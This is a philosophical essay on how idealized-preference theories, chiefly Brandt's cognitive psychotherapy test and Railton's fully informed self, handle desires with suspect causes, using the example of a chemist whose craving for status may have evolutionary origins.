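# How idealized-preference theories treat desires with suspect origins

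## What it means to test a desire by its causes

Idealized-preference theories in moral philosophy hold that a person's good, or the right aim for someone acting on that person's behalf, depends on what the person would want under specified better conditions, such as full information or clearer thinking. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), and Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), developed two of the best-known versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposed a version for humanity as a whole, as the first thing a superintelligent AI should act on. The better conditions usually include self-knowledge, and people who knew everything about themselves would know where their desires came from. They would find that some of their desires had unflattering causes, such as an advertising campaign or the mating habits of remote ancestors.

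### The status case

Suppose Owen, a chemist, cares a great deal about his standing among other people. He wants colleagues to defer to him and strangers to know his name, apart from any salary this might bring. Then he reads that this desire was common among his ancestors because it won them mates. Should he, or anyone looking after his interests, now give it less weight?

The story Owen reads has some support. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 statistical results and found that men of higher status had more reproductive success. The correlation was 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so status alone would account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation between men. Among other male primates, the correlation between rank and mating success was much higher, at 0.80. In societies where men can take several wives,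 status correlated with having more children (0.25) and with mating success (0.20), but only weakly with children's survival (0.08). "It won mates" is therefore a fair summary, though it is strongly worded for such a modest effect.

The evidence covers only men, and it concerns status rather than the desire for it. The researchers measured status by strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence. It is a further inference, though a natural one, that the desire for status spread along with its rewards. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* also traces people's habit of monitoring their rank to the reproductive benefits of having it. But the strength of the desire varies from person to person, as *Be careful what you wish for* notes, so the ancestral story can at most explain why such a drive is common. Owen's upbringing may explain why his is so strong, or why he directs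 it at other chemists. A desire can have causes at several levels, and anyone who tests it by its causes has to decide which of them matter. We can assume for the sake of argument that the ancestral story is true.

Philosophers distinguish instrumental desires, which are for something as a means to something else, from intrinsic desires, which are for something for its own sake. One desire can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because worry would otherwise keep him awake. If Owen wanted status only to get a bigger house, and status wouldn't get him one, he could drop the desire without examining its history. An intrinsic desire for status is harder to assess. Reproduction helps explain why Owen has this desire, but that doesn't mean he wants status as a means to finding mates.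 The drive helped his ancestors pass on their genes, while Owen may not want children at all.

### From actual to idealized preferences

On the simplest desire-based theory of a person's good, something is good for you if and only if you desire it. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a standard counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country, craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but cannot tell, and milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would soon make him better. In Yudkowsky's simpler example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Neither man would get what he was after if his request were granted. The obvious repair is to go by what each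 would ask for if he knew the facts.

These cases are easy because correcting the mistake doesn't change the person's ends. Lonnie wants to feel better both before and after the correction. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) makes the same observation about a stock example in which someone mistakes petrol for gin and is wrong only about means. Some philosophers would correct only mistakes of this kind. Sobel cites Donald Hubin, who gives authority to people's actual intrinsic desires and uses information only to find out what would satisfy them. On a view like Hubin's, the ancestral story gives no reason to discount Owen's desire as long as he has it, because Owen has made no mistake about how to get what he wants.

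Many idealized-preference theorists also let information reshape intrinsic desires. Their critics, most thoroughly David Enoch, ask what justifies this. If desires are what make things good for people, why prefer the desires a person would have to the ones the person has? Sobel answers that an intrinsic desire that depends on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not a desire for that object as it is. For example, Owen may want eminence because he imagines it consists mostly of applause, when it consists mostly of committee work. If he would lose the desire once he knew this, he wanted the applause rather than eminence itself.

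That answer works well for facts about the thing wanted. But Owen's discovery about his ancestors is a fact about his desire for high standing. High standing would be just as pleasant or tedious for him as before, unless the knowledge itself spoils his enjoyment. So a theorist who thinks origins matter must count more facts as relevant than Sobel's rationale supports, and needs a reason for adding them. Railton does include more facts, since his idealized person has full information about the actual person's history, psychology and circumstances. But that doesn't settle whether information about a desire's origins should make any difference.

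### Three filters

An origin-sensitive filter is any part of an idealized-preference theory that can stop a desire from counting because of how it was caused. There are three main kinds.

A survival test excludes a desire if vivid knowledge of the facts, including the desire's causes, would extinguish it. Brandt's theory is the model. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the desires whose satisfaction adds to a person's well-being are those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", Brandt's term for repeated and vivid confrontation with relevant facts. To apply the test to Owen, one would have him go over the ancestral story many times, in detail, and see whether the drive faded. His opinion of the drive would affect the result only by helping to cause the fading.

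An endorsement test depends on a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. Owen wants status, and he may also want not to want it. The test excludes a desire if the idealized person would not want it to count. Railton applies this kind of test when he appeals to what a fully informed self would want the ordinary self to want, and so does Yudkowsky when he proposes to count only the desires that people would want counted. If an Owen who knew everything and reasoned without error considered the ordinary Owen, awake at midnight checking who has cited him, and wished he cared about something else, the test would exclude the craving for status, however strong it was.

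That verdict need not depend on facts about ancestors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, second-order desires are typically instrumental. For example, someone may want not to act on an urge to yell at a drunken reveller because the reveller might throw rocks at the window. Similarly, the informed Owen may want the craving gone because it costs him sleep and friends, and he could reach that view without learning anything about evolution. A desire's origins affect the result of an endorsement test only if learning about them changes what the idealized person wants.

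A history test excludes a desire if the process that formed it fails some standard, even if the desire would persist and its owner approves of it. The result for Owen depends heavily on the standard. Suppose that a process passes only if it tends to produce desires whose satisfaction is good for the people who have them. Then selection for mating success looks doubtful, because it would have spread the drive whether the men who had it were contented or miserable, as long as they left more children. But this standard presupposes some idea of what is good for people, which a desire-based theory is supposed to explain. A less demanding standard might exclude only manipulation and coercion by others. Owen's drive would pass it, because nobody manipulated or coerced him into having it.

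The three tests can give different results for the same desire. If the drive persists through every retelling of the story, but the informed Owen still wishes that the ordinary one were rid of it, it passes a survival test and fails an endorsement test. Railton allows for this outcome. He writes that people who learned that their informed selves would want them not to want something would have stronger doubts about the desire, but that these doubts might not be enough to remove it. The reverse is also possible. The drive might fade when Owen learns the facts, even though the informed Owen would have liked the ordinary one to keep it, perhaps because without it he would never finish an experiment. And if the drive neither fades nor troubles the informed Owen, it passes both tests but can still fail a history test with a demanding standard.

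### Learning a cause and judging it

Owen gains a belief about the past from his reading. Judging a desire with such a past to be suspect is a second step, and he could accept the history without taking it. The two are easy to confuse because an evolutionary explanation of a motive often sounds as if it discredits the motive.

Many people want their children's welfare for its own sake, and natural selection presumably favoured that desire at least as strongly as the desire for status. It would be odd for a parent who learned this to conclude that their children mattered less. If knowing that a desire has a reproductive cause were enough to discredit it, both desires would be discredited. Anyone who thinks worse of only the desire for status must be relying on something more, perhaps a dislike of rivalry or a view about which causes are respectable.

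A person's reaction to the cause of a desire may also depend on how someone describes it. Von Rueden and Jaeggi distinguish dominance, the ability to inflict costs on others, from prestige, the ability to confer benefits on them, and either can bring a man status. Owen may be ashamed of what he inherited if he hears that his forebears won their wives by bullying, but pleased with it if he hears that they earned their neighbours' regard by hunting well and sharing the meat. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* lends the kinder account some support, since it describes status in small ancestral bands as resting more on competence and generosity than on possessions. The correlation of 0.19 fits either account.

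A survival test works without anyone judging the desire's cause. Brandt's procedure even excludes value-laden language, so that if the desire disappears, it does so because of the facts. An endorsement test needs a judge, and knowing the facts does not settle what the judge should approve. Shemmer argues that the informed self in Railton's theory must apply some standards in deciding what to want for the actual self, and that Railton has not supplied them. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards people means aiming at their well-being, which is the notion under analysis. In a history test, the theorist makes the judgement at the start, when choosing the standard.

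### Selection and reflective stability

The status drive is one example of a value that is common because of selection. Selection here means that a trait or value spreads because its carriers leave more copies of it. This happens most familiarly through genes, but it also happens through culture. A creed whose followers raise large families in the faith will tend to grow relative to one whose followers do not. Competition among agents can have the same effect. If the most ruthless traders in a market bankrupt the others, the remaining traders will be ruthless, even though no trader's values have changed.

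A value that spreads in any of these ways may or may not be good for the people who hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some desires may be innate, such as those for pleasure, gentle touch and adequate food, and selection presumably helped produce all of them. A filter that removed every desire with such origins would leave very little of what is good for anyone.

A value, or set of values, is reflectively stable if its holder would keep it after full information and reflection, including reflection on its causes. A craving that persists against its owner's considered wishes does not count as kept. Yudkowsky thinks that every human being is inconsistent under reflection, with parts they would change if they could. If so, nobody's present values are stable as a complete set, though particular values may be. Owen's drive would be stable if he knew the whole ancestral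 story behind it, thought it through, and still wanted high standing without wishing that he didn't. A desire like that will ordinarily pass both a survival test and an endorsement test, so a history test is the most likely ground for removing it.

When people learn that one of their desires has a suspect cause, should that desire stop counting towards their good, and which test should decide this? Would any of the tests remove values that spread because they helped the people who held them reproduce or compete, or would those values stay if they are stable under reflection?

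## Brandt: desires that survive repeated exposure to the facts

Brandt wanted to criticise intrinsic desires without relying on anyone's values, including his own. He held that what people do depends on their current desires and their beliefs about what their actions will bring about. Correcting the beliefs therefore improves their choices only so far. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, describes Brandt's two grades of rationality. An action is rational "to a first approximation" if the person would still have done it with the best available beliefs and the same desires. It is fully rational if the person would have done it with the best available beliefs and only rational desires. Owen, the chemist who craves standing, may know exactly how to win prizes and still fall short of full rationality if his craving is irrational.

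The test of desires was important to Brandt because he proposed to replace "good" with "rationally desired". He claimed that, in the uses that matter to philosophy, a sentence with "good" makes no identifiable point that a sentence with "rationally desired" could not make. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, calls this the substitution thesis. Brandt offered it as a reform of language, which is an improvement only if the test itself contains no value words. Sennett suspects that the thesis relies too heavily on the word "identifiable". R. M. Hare had argued that moral language has a prescriptive meaning, and Brandt may be leaving out whatever a description can't capture. But even if "good" means more than "rationally desired", the test could still pick out the desires whose satisfaction is good for people, and only this weaker claim matters for Owen.

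The test also supports Brandt's moral theory. In *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium*, Brandt (1990) examines John Rawls's method of justifying moral principles. He compares its results with those of asking what moral system we would want for our society if we were fully rational and expected to spend our lives in it.

### Cognitive psychotherapy

Cognitive psychotherapy requires going over the facts repeatedly, vividly, and at a suitable time. Loeb (1995) quotes a short description of the procedure, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Despite its name, it is not a school of therapy. Brandt had studied the research on psychotherapy at length and noticed that many treatments work partly by confronting patients with facts about what they want or fear, and he adopted only that part.

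Brandt ruled out, among other things, the prestige of another person, evaluative language, external rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. As Sennett explains, any of these could introduce values covertly. Suppose a mentor whom Owen reveres tells him that ambition is vulgar, and his ambition fades. It might have faded only because he reveres the mentor. Or suppose Owen has to pay a fine every time he looks up his citations, and he eventually loses interest. He has learned to avoid fines, and facts about high standing played no part in the change.

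The information must be available and relevant. Adrian Piper, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, points out that Brandt counts information as relevant if it would affect the desire, which she finds circular. The restriction seems harmless as a way of saving effort, since also going over facts that would not affect the desire would not change the outcome. But it gives facts about a desire's origins no special standing. The ancestral story belongs in Owen's cognitive psychotherapy only if going over it would change how much he wants to be eminent, and the same is true of facts about committee meetings.

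In "Rational Desires" (1969–70), Brandt defines an irrational desire as one that would not survive its holder's "vivid awareness of knowable propositions". A rational desire is one that is not irrational. He adds that calling a desire rational does not imply that it would be irrational to lack it, so one chemist may rationally want fame while another rationally wants to be left alone. In the 1979 book he also calls a desire rational if cognitive psychotherapy would produce it. In an example from Hubin, a woman who learns how much pleasure skydiving would give her comes to want to skydive, and her new desire is rational in this sense.

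Sennett objects that these definitions leave no room for desires that are neither rational nor irrational. We could call a desire irrational if cognitive psychotherapy would alter it, rational if the therapy would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the therapy would have no effect. If Owen's craving stayed the same through a hundred recitals of the facts, "non-rational" might seem the fairest description. Brandt's choice of words does little harm as long as we read "rational" as "not ruled out". It matters more once "rationally desired" replaces "good", because a desire that exposure to the facts doesn't change then contributes to a person's good just as a desire that the facts support does.

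### How people learn and unlearn desires

Brandt took his psychology from classical learning theory, which explains a desire by what has accompanied its object in the person's experience. In contiguity conditioning, when something neutral repeatedly occurs together with something already pleasant, people begin to respond to it in the same way and come to want it too. In an example of Piper's, babies who get comfort and condensed milk together may grow into adults with an overwhelming craving for condensed milk. Aversions arise in the same way. Children who associate play with their parents' disapproval may become adults who can't relax or enjoy a joke. Likings then spread by stimulus generalization. People who have learned to like one thing also like things that resemble it, and like them more the closer the resemblance.

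Conditioning can turn a means into an end. Hubin imagines someone who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Telling her that the water is off would not remove the desire, because she isn't after water. By Brandt's definition her desire is intrinsic, since it would persist even if she stopped thinking about its consequences. Correcting people's beliefs about means does not change desires like hers, so Brandt needed a test that would apply to them.

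People can unlearn a desire in three ways. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing that used to accompany the object, and the object begins to repel them. In inhibition, the pleasant thing stops coming, and after enough disappointments the object no longer attracts them, a weakening that learning theorists call extinction. In discrimination, people remind themselves of the differences between the object and the things it resembles, which stops a liking from spreading to things that don't merit it. Piper considers discrimination the most important of the three for Brandt's argument.

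Brandt hoped people could do all this in thought. The woman who craves condensed milk would tell herself, vividly and often, that the milk only happened to come with the comfort, and that her friends can comfort her now. Each repetition brings the milk to mind without the comfort and distinguishes the two. She could also dwell on how sick she feels after the third tin. Whether words and images can have the same effect as experience is an empirical question, and laboratory studies of extinction bear on it. Piper thinks Brandt's account of reflection as a kind of verbal self-stimulation is too undeveloped to settle the question. She argues that he would need to explain how verbal information combines with emotion, desire and memory deeply enough to change what people do.

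One reason learning a desire's cause might help to remove it, on this psychology, is that the cause shows which association needs undoing. A man who is afraid of dogs can remind himself that few dogs bite. If he also remembers the Alsatian that bit him when he was six, he can tell himself that the spaniel in front of him is not that Alsatian. Knowing the history makes the treatment more precise, even if it doesn't make him think any worse of his fear.

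### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt describes four kinds of mistaken desire, and he picks out each of them by how it arose.

Some desires come from false beliefs. In Piper's example, a woman wants to become a stockbroker because she thinks it will satisfy her parents' wish for her to be financially secure for life. She then discovers that they care more about her happiness and don't think it requires that kind of security. As described, her desire seems instrumental, so correcting her belief should be enough to remove it. It becomes a case for cognitive psychotherapy if, after years of imagining the career together with her parents' approval, she has come to want it for its own sake. Calling the desire mistaken then means that a false belief started the process that produced it.

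Other desires and aversions come from advertising or cultural prejudice, without any experience of the thing. Someone may look down on a low-prestige occupation that they would find quite satisfying. Owen might dread the idea of teaching in a school, though he has never taught, because everyone he grew up with dreaded it. His aversion is mistaken because of where it came from. A former teacher who hated the work might have an equally strong aversion that was not mistaken.

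People also generalize from untypical examples, as when someone who was once bitten by a dog assumes that all dogs are likely to bite. Their aversion to dogs does come from experience, but from an unrepresentative sample.

Finally, severe deprivation early in life can produce exaggerated drives. Piper's examples are a drive for power that began in childhood powerlessness, a drive for wealth that began in poverty, and a drive for recognition that began in neglect. Owen's case may belong here, if his parents hardly noticed him. He would have learned to crave attention when he got little of it, and kept craving it long after strangers began asking him to give lectures.

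All four descriptions are about a desire's past. If two chemists want recognition equally strongly, one because of childhood neglect and the other because she has had some and enjoyed it, only the first desire is mistaken by these descriptions. But a desire with one of these origins is irrational only if it would also give way when the person goes over the facts, so the four kinds are best read as predictions about which desires would give way.

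Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, gives a reason not to reject a desire just because it began badly. The desire may later acquire rational grounds, just as a belief that began in prejudice may turn out to have good evidence behind it. Shope complains that Brandt ignores this possibility, but a survival test can allow for it. If someone went into medicine out of snobbery but now finds the work absorbing, a reminder of the snobbery will probably not put her off.

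The predictions themselves are open to doubt. Piper questions whether people would lose their desire for a wealthy life by reflecting on their early poverty. They might congratulate themselves when they remember it, and want wealth even more. Or the desire might be too deeply embedded in their character to remove. Similarly, Owen might decide that a neglected child becoming a famous chemist makes a splendid story, and that it should end with a prize.

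### Christmas carols and mothers

Every learned desire has some accidental details in its history, so in principle people could weaken almost any of them by reminding themselves often enough that the thing they like is different from the thing that first made them like it. Brandt warned that if a desire were irrational whenever it could conceivably shrink under such treatment, the irrational desires would include a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. A man may love carols because they came with presents and a warm house. He might lose that love if he kept reminding himself that carols and presents are different things, but that possibility would be a strange reason to call him irrational.

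Brandt answers that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". The liking for carols is therefore irrational only if it really would fade, and being able to imagine it fading isn't enough. The phrase "to the extent" also makes irrationality a matter of degree. If Owen's craving would lose a third of its strength and then hold steady, the remaining two-thirds would, on the natural reading, still count towards his good.

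Piper replies that this is no distinction, because we can still only conceive of what would actually happen under imagined conditions. But what would happen does seem to differ from what could conceivably happen. A teacup dropped on a stone floor could conceivably stay whole, but it would break. Piper suggests that Brandt should have said "will actually diminish", which would tie his account to observable fact. But then a desire that nobody ever put through the procedure could never be irrational, however foolish it was. Her practical objection is stronger. If a desire's rationality depends on what would really happen, nobody can say which desires are rational without evidence about the people who have them. Brandt needs to identify rational desires before he has that evidence, because he goes on to argue that benevolent desires are rational.

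Shope's main objection is also to the word "would". He thinks that definitions of rational desire fail when they depend on what would happen in a hypothetical situation, and he proposes asking instead whether relevant factors have had too little influence on the desire in the actual one. Hypothetical procedures are worrying because people may react to the procedure itself, as Hubin's examples show. Your desire to spend your life with someone might not survive knowing every thought that person has ever had. Hubin's own desire for tripe might not survive repeated, vivid reminders of where tripe comes from. Hubin sees nothing irrational in having either desire, or in acting on it while it lasts. Cognitive psychotherapy could just as easily remove these desires by acting on your insecurity or his squeamishness as by acting on a fault in the desires.

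Brandt's answer about carols doesn't help with these cases, because these desires really would diminish. He might borrow Sobel's point about desires that depend on a false picture of their object. That point has some force for the beloved, who may have been partly imaginary, but less for the tripe, which tastes the same whatever the diner is thinking about.

Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire should survive the facts, not whether it would. He contrasts his cases with an investor who wants shares in a company called Megamotors without knowing that they are about to crash. Her desire should go, because she wants to make money and the shares won't make her any. An intrinsic desire serves no further aim that could explain why it ought to go. Hubin infers that people have reason to satisfy such desires even when cognitive psychotherapy would remove them. To disagree, Brandt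 would have to treat the facts' effect on a desire as authoritative, which Hubin's examples give reason to doubt. If Owen lost his ambition because he could no longer think of a prize ceremony without picturing ancestors mating, it would be hard to say whether he had learned something about the ambition or only that he was easily disgusted.

### Desires too firmly learned to remove

The test may also remove too few desires. Brandt acknowledged that some desires resist extinction because people learned them "so firmly" at an early age. "By my definition these qualify as rational," he wrote, conceding only that this might be surprising.

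Sennett thinks it is much worse than surprising. One man eats compulsively though he fully understands the danger to his health. Another can't control his drinking even after losing his family, job and friends. If going over these facts would make no difference to their cravings, both cravings are rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett calls it speculation at best to insist that the drinker has not really taken in the facts. In Piper's version, someone's desire for alcoholic oblivion is unmoved by medical findings about what alcohol does to the liver. Brandt's definition then makes those findings irrelevant to the desire's rationality, so nobody can criticise the drinker for failing to take relevant information seriously.

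Sennett also describes an extreme case, a psychotic adult so withdrawn that no cognitive treatment has any effect, so all of that person's desires would qualify as rational. Brandt could fairly answer that he was writing about people who function normally. But many such people have an obsession or an ingrained habit that is just as unresponsive to information, and Sennett suggests that they differ from the psychotic adult only in degree.

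Sennett doesn't discuss one possible defence. Hubin describes a view, in the tradition of David Hume, on which people can have good reason to get rid of an intrinsic desire because of its effect on their other desires. The drinker wanted his family, his job and his friends, and lost all three because of the craving. He has every reason to seek help, even if the craving is rational in Brandt's sense. The result is less alarming if nobody has to conclude that he should go on drinking. But satisfying the craving still counts towards his good, even though his other desires outweigh it. And the defence fails when a stubborn desire doesn't conflict with other strong desires. If Owen's upbringing had left him caring only about eminence, he would have little reason of this kind to get rid of that desire.

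The test also has the odd result that more thorough training makes an aversion more likely to count as rational. If a parent teaches a child to despise manual work, the aversion may later dissolve in the face of the facts if the teaching was half-hearted, but may survive any exposure to them if it was relentless from early childhood, and so qualify as rational. The two aversions differ only in how thoroughly they were taught. They have the same kind of origin, and both fit Brandt's own description of culturally acquired attitudes.

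Norman Daniels, in "Can Cognitive Psychotherapy Reconcile Reason and Desire?" (1983), which Sennett quotes, concluded that cognitive psychotherapy is too weak. Brandt does not let us call in an expert therapist, use drugs, or change behaviour by reward and punishment. Daniels suggests an intermediate approach that would use more powerful techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. This would deal with the stubborn aversion to manual work, but we would need a way to identify clearly mistaken desires that doesn't depend on whether they fade, since a sufficiently powerful drug might remove any desire, including a mother's love for her children. If we identified them by a list of bad origins, Brandt's survival test would become a test of a desire's history, and the drug would only remove the desires that failed it.

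Daniels also argues that Brandt can't consistently hold to two requirements he tries to meet. The first is that justification in ethics must rest on facts and logic alone. The second is that a moral code must appeal to desires that people actually have or would rationally have, so that it doesn't alienate them. A desire that is too firmly learned to remove shows how the two might conflict. Facts and logic have had no influence on it, which is a reason for a theory to leave it out. But it is as much a part of the person as anything else is, and leaving it out would imply that the person's good has nothing to do with something they care about deeply.

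### Whether the facts do the work

Brandt's theory requires that the facts themselves, rather than some other part of the procedure, make a desire fade. Sennett doubts that Brandt can separate the two. Many of the treatments Brandt drew on combine information with relaxation or self-hypnosis, apparently because people absorb information about their desires more readily when they are relaxed. If the relaxation is essential, the success of the whole treatment is not evidence that the facts would work alone. Brandt also keeps some ingredients that are not obviously informational. A person can rationally believe that the train leaves at nine without hearing it repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate moment. Sennett admits that repetition and vividness are less objectionable than prestige or reward, since they don't seem to bring in values, but he finds the choice of ingredients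 arbitrary.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raises the question of how the person represents the facts. Owen could review von Rueden and Jaeggi's result as a single number, a scatter plot, or a film in which a proud hunter comes home to three wives and a crowd of children. All three could be accurate and free of value words, but they would probably affect him very differently. Telling him to choose the most vivid version wouldn't settle which to use, because a film of the hunter's rival going home alone would be just as vivid. Without a rule for choosing, there may be no single answer to whether his craving would survive the facts, only a separate answer for each way of presenting them. Any rule that favoured one presentation would need a justification that the facts don't supply.

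Sennett also objects that even if bare facts worked perfectly, Brandt could not infer from the effect of information that desires can be rational or irrational, because drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis can change desires too. A behaviourist could infer just as well from the effect of rewards that desires are conditioned responses, and a pharmacologist could infer from the effect of drugs that they are states of the nervous system. Sennett argues that beliefs are different, because evidence is part of the normal process of forming them, whereas a drug changes a belief by disrupting that process. He sees no comparable argument that information is part of the normal formation of desires rather than another way of interfering with them.

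This objection weakens Brandt's use of the word "rational" more than the test itself. We might still care whether our desires survive exposure to the facts, but not whether they survive a course of pills, because we want to live without deceiving ourselves. But that is a preference about how to live, and Brandt had hoped to avoid relying on such premises.

Piper argues that Brandt conflates two processes. In one, associations between ideas strengthen or weaken with repetition; in the other, a person thinks about what there is reason to want. She compares his theory with John Stuart Mill's claim that the higher pleasures are those that informed people prefer. Their preference might be what makes a pleasure higher, or it might be a sign that they recognise a quality the pleasure already has. Piper reads Mill as meaning the second. Brandt's view of rational desire is like the first, since he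 treats a desire as rational just because it survives, for whatever reason. In her view, he has distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but has not shown which desires are rational. The case of the compulsive eater suggests that the surviving desires may not even be healthy.

Brandt expected complaints about his psychology. Early in the 1979 book, he says he will state the generalizations he relies on and give evidence for them where he can. He adds that if they need modification, he will at least have shown how to use psychological theory to establish normative principles, and others can do the same with better theories. That is a reasonable reply to Daniels's worry that classical learning theory may be only a fragment of an adequate theory of learning. But it doesn't help with stubborn desires, because however good the psychology, some desires may survive repeated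 exposure to the facts, and these will be rational by Brandt's definition.

### Brandt's later list and unlearned likings

Brandt went on working on these questions into the 1990s. The subject of *Facts, values, and morality* (1996) is how people can justify their value judgements and moral beliefs. He also restated his test of desires in a paper called "The Rational Criticism of Preferences", which appeared in a collection edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), *Preferences*. According to the abstract, reflection can alter a preference when the person sees that it results from one of seven defects:

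- inadequate representation of the facts
- the influence of a temporary motivational state
- generalization from abnormal cases
- overlooking unpleasant facts about the object
- failure to make discriminations
- suggestions by teachers
- false or unjustified factual beliefs.

Three of the original four kinds of mistake are recognisable here, with teachers in place of the wider culture. Early deprivation is no longer listed separately. Several of the additions, such as overlooking unpleasant facts, concern how people think about an object now as much as how they came to want it. Brandt suggests saying that someone has rationally criticised a preference if reflection on these defects "results in a modification of the preference". A defective preference that does not change on reflection therefore still does not count as rationally criticised. The phrase "results in" is closer to Piper's "will"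 than to the earlier "would", though a single phrase in an abstract is slight evidence that Brandt had changed his mind.

The same abstract addresses likings that people do not learn. Brandt sets aside bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, which he says have a different status because chemical imbalances in the body determine them. He then writes that "many events are pleasant for evolutionary reasons", and explains that individuals would not survive if they did not find these events pleasant and therefore want them. He doesn't include an evolutionary origin among the seven defects. He could not easily do so, because conditioning has to start from something already pleasant, and if every unlearned liking were a mistake, every desire built on one would be mistaken too.

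Brandt's explanation appeals to the survival of the individual and doesn't mention likings that spread because they won mates, as in the ancestral story about status. His learning theory suggests that if Owen's craving had an unlearned core, he couldn't treat it by looking for the association that created it, as the man who feared dogs looked for the Alsatian, because there would be none in his own life. He could still dwell on the sleepless nights and the committee meetings, and hope that the thought of eminence would begin to make him feel tired.

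## Railton: what a fully informed self would want for you

By Brandt's test, a craving that no exposure to the facts will shift counts towards a person's good, even if the person, knowing all the facts, wishes it would go away. In Railton's theory, whether the craving counts depends on that wish. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, credits Brandt's work on rational desire but fears that Brandt would find much of the result wrong-headed.

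### A and A+

Railton begins with people's wants, conscious or unconscious, which he compares to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to us because of its properties and our makeup. Similarly, Owen wants eminence because of what eminence is like, his makeup and his circumstances. Railton calls the facts that underlie a want its reduction basis.

Since people's wants are often mistaken, Railton imagines an improved version of an actual person, A. This improved version, A+, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and knows all the facts about A's body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, and the laws that govern them. A+ also never errs in choosing means to his ends. Railton then considers what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ found himself in A's actual condition. Whatever satisfies the interests A+ would pick out in this way is good for A. Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986)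 defines a person's good more briefly as what he would want himself to want or pursue if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning.

"Good" here means good for the person, which may differ from what is morally good. Railton accepts that some people may be so constituted that they need "some not-very-appetizing things" to flourish. He would rather call a cruel desire morally bad than deny that satisfying it could benefit the person who has it.

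For Railton, facts about A, not the wishes of A+, make something good for A. A+ is the person who would respond to those facts correctly. Railton compares A+ to someone who knows the laws of physics and the exact state of a sample of uranium, and who puts the chance of a certain rate of decay at one in five. That judgement is right because of the uranium, which would behave the same way if nobody had an opinion about it. If psychologists had a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, they could work out A's interests from the facts about him without imagining A+.

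### Why A+ is asked for advice

Railton asks A+ to advise A, rather than asking what A+ wants for himself. A+ already knows everything, so he has no wish to learn more, and if his wants for himself determined what was good for A, learning would be no good for A. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Roughly, someone commits it by defining a thing in terms of what would happen under some condition, without noticing that the condition would change the thing itself. Shope found it in Rawls's definition of "good", among other places. Railton avoids the mistake about learning because A+, who has no use for a chemistry course himself, can see that he would want one if he were back in A's position.

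The same precaution matters for Owen. His informed self, Owen-Plus, would know exactly how good his own experiments were, so he might not care what other chemists thought of them. It doesn't follow that Owen shouldn't care, since he may have no better evidence than his colleagues' opinion.

A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), describes a case that the precaution doesn't cover. Suppose A's strongest desire is never to become stupider than he has been, and he would rather die than let it happen. A+ may share this desire. When he imagines being in A's condition, he imagines a catastrophic loss of intelligence and so wants to die, even though A has lost nothing. The post credits Liz Harman with two repairs. We could read the desire as referring to A's actual level of intelligence, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A is. Or we could ask A+ what he would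 want if he were A and always had been. He would have to set aside much of what he knows about himself, but the post notes that children do this every day when they play.

Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside. Giving people knowledge may disturb the psychology we hoped to observe, much as asking people about their preferences can alter their answers. He says this calls for caution and a "perturbation theory", but he doesn't think we should give up the idea of a person's real interests.

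### Lonnie and Tad

Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk, has an informed self called Lonnie-Plus. Lonnie-Plus knows what each drink would do to Lonnie, including that clear fluids would help with his homesickness. He also takes into account how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Lonnie-Plus may not be thirsty himself, but in Lonnie's place he would want to want clear fluids, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy such a want. The facts that make clear fluids good for Lonnie include his present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, and what he can buy nearby.

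Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is also dehydrated but wants clear fluids. Tad drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Whether Tad knows how to treat dehydration or is just lucky, his wants match his interests better than Lonnie's do, which helps explain why he recovers first.

The advice does not depend on what caused either man's desire. Lonnie craves milk because it is familiar, and Lonnie-Plus knows this, but he advises against milk because of what it would do to Lonnie's stomach. If a dishonest advertisement had made Tad want clear fluids, Tad-Plus would still tell him to drink them.

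### What A+ does with a desire's history

A+ knows A's whole history, so Owen-Plus knows about the neglectful parents, if there were any, and about the ancestral story, if it is true. But Railton doesn't require him to give a desire less weight because it was badly caused. The only rationality Railton gives him is skill in choosing means to ends, which doesn't include judging which causes of a desire are acceptable. Owen-Plus might still want Owen not to have the craving, and the craving's origins could contribute to this in several ways.

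A false belief may cause a desire. Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. The wish disappears once the mistake is corrected. Similarly, if Owen wants eminence only because he believes that eminent chemists are never lonely, and Owen-Plus knows several who are, Owen-Plus will not want him to pursue it for that reason. The origin discredits the desire here because the desire still depends on the false belief that produced it.

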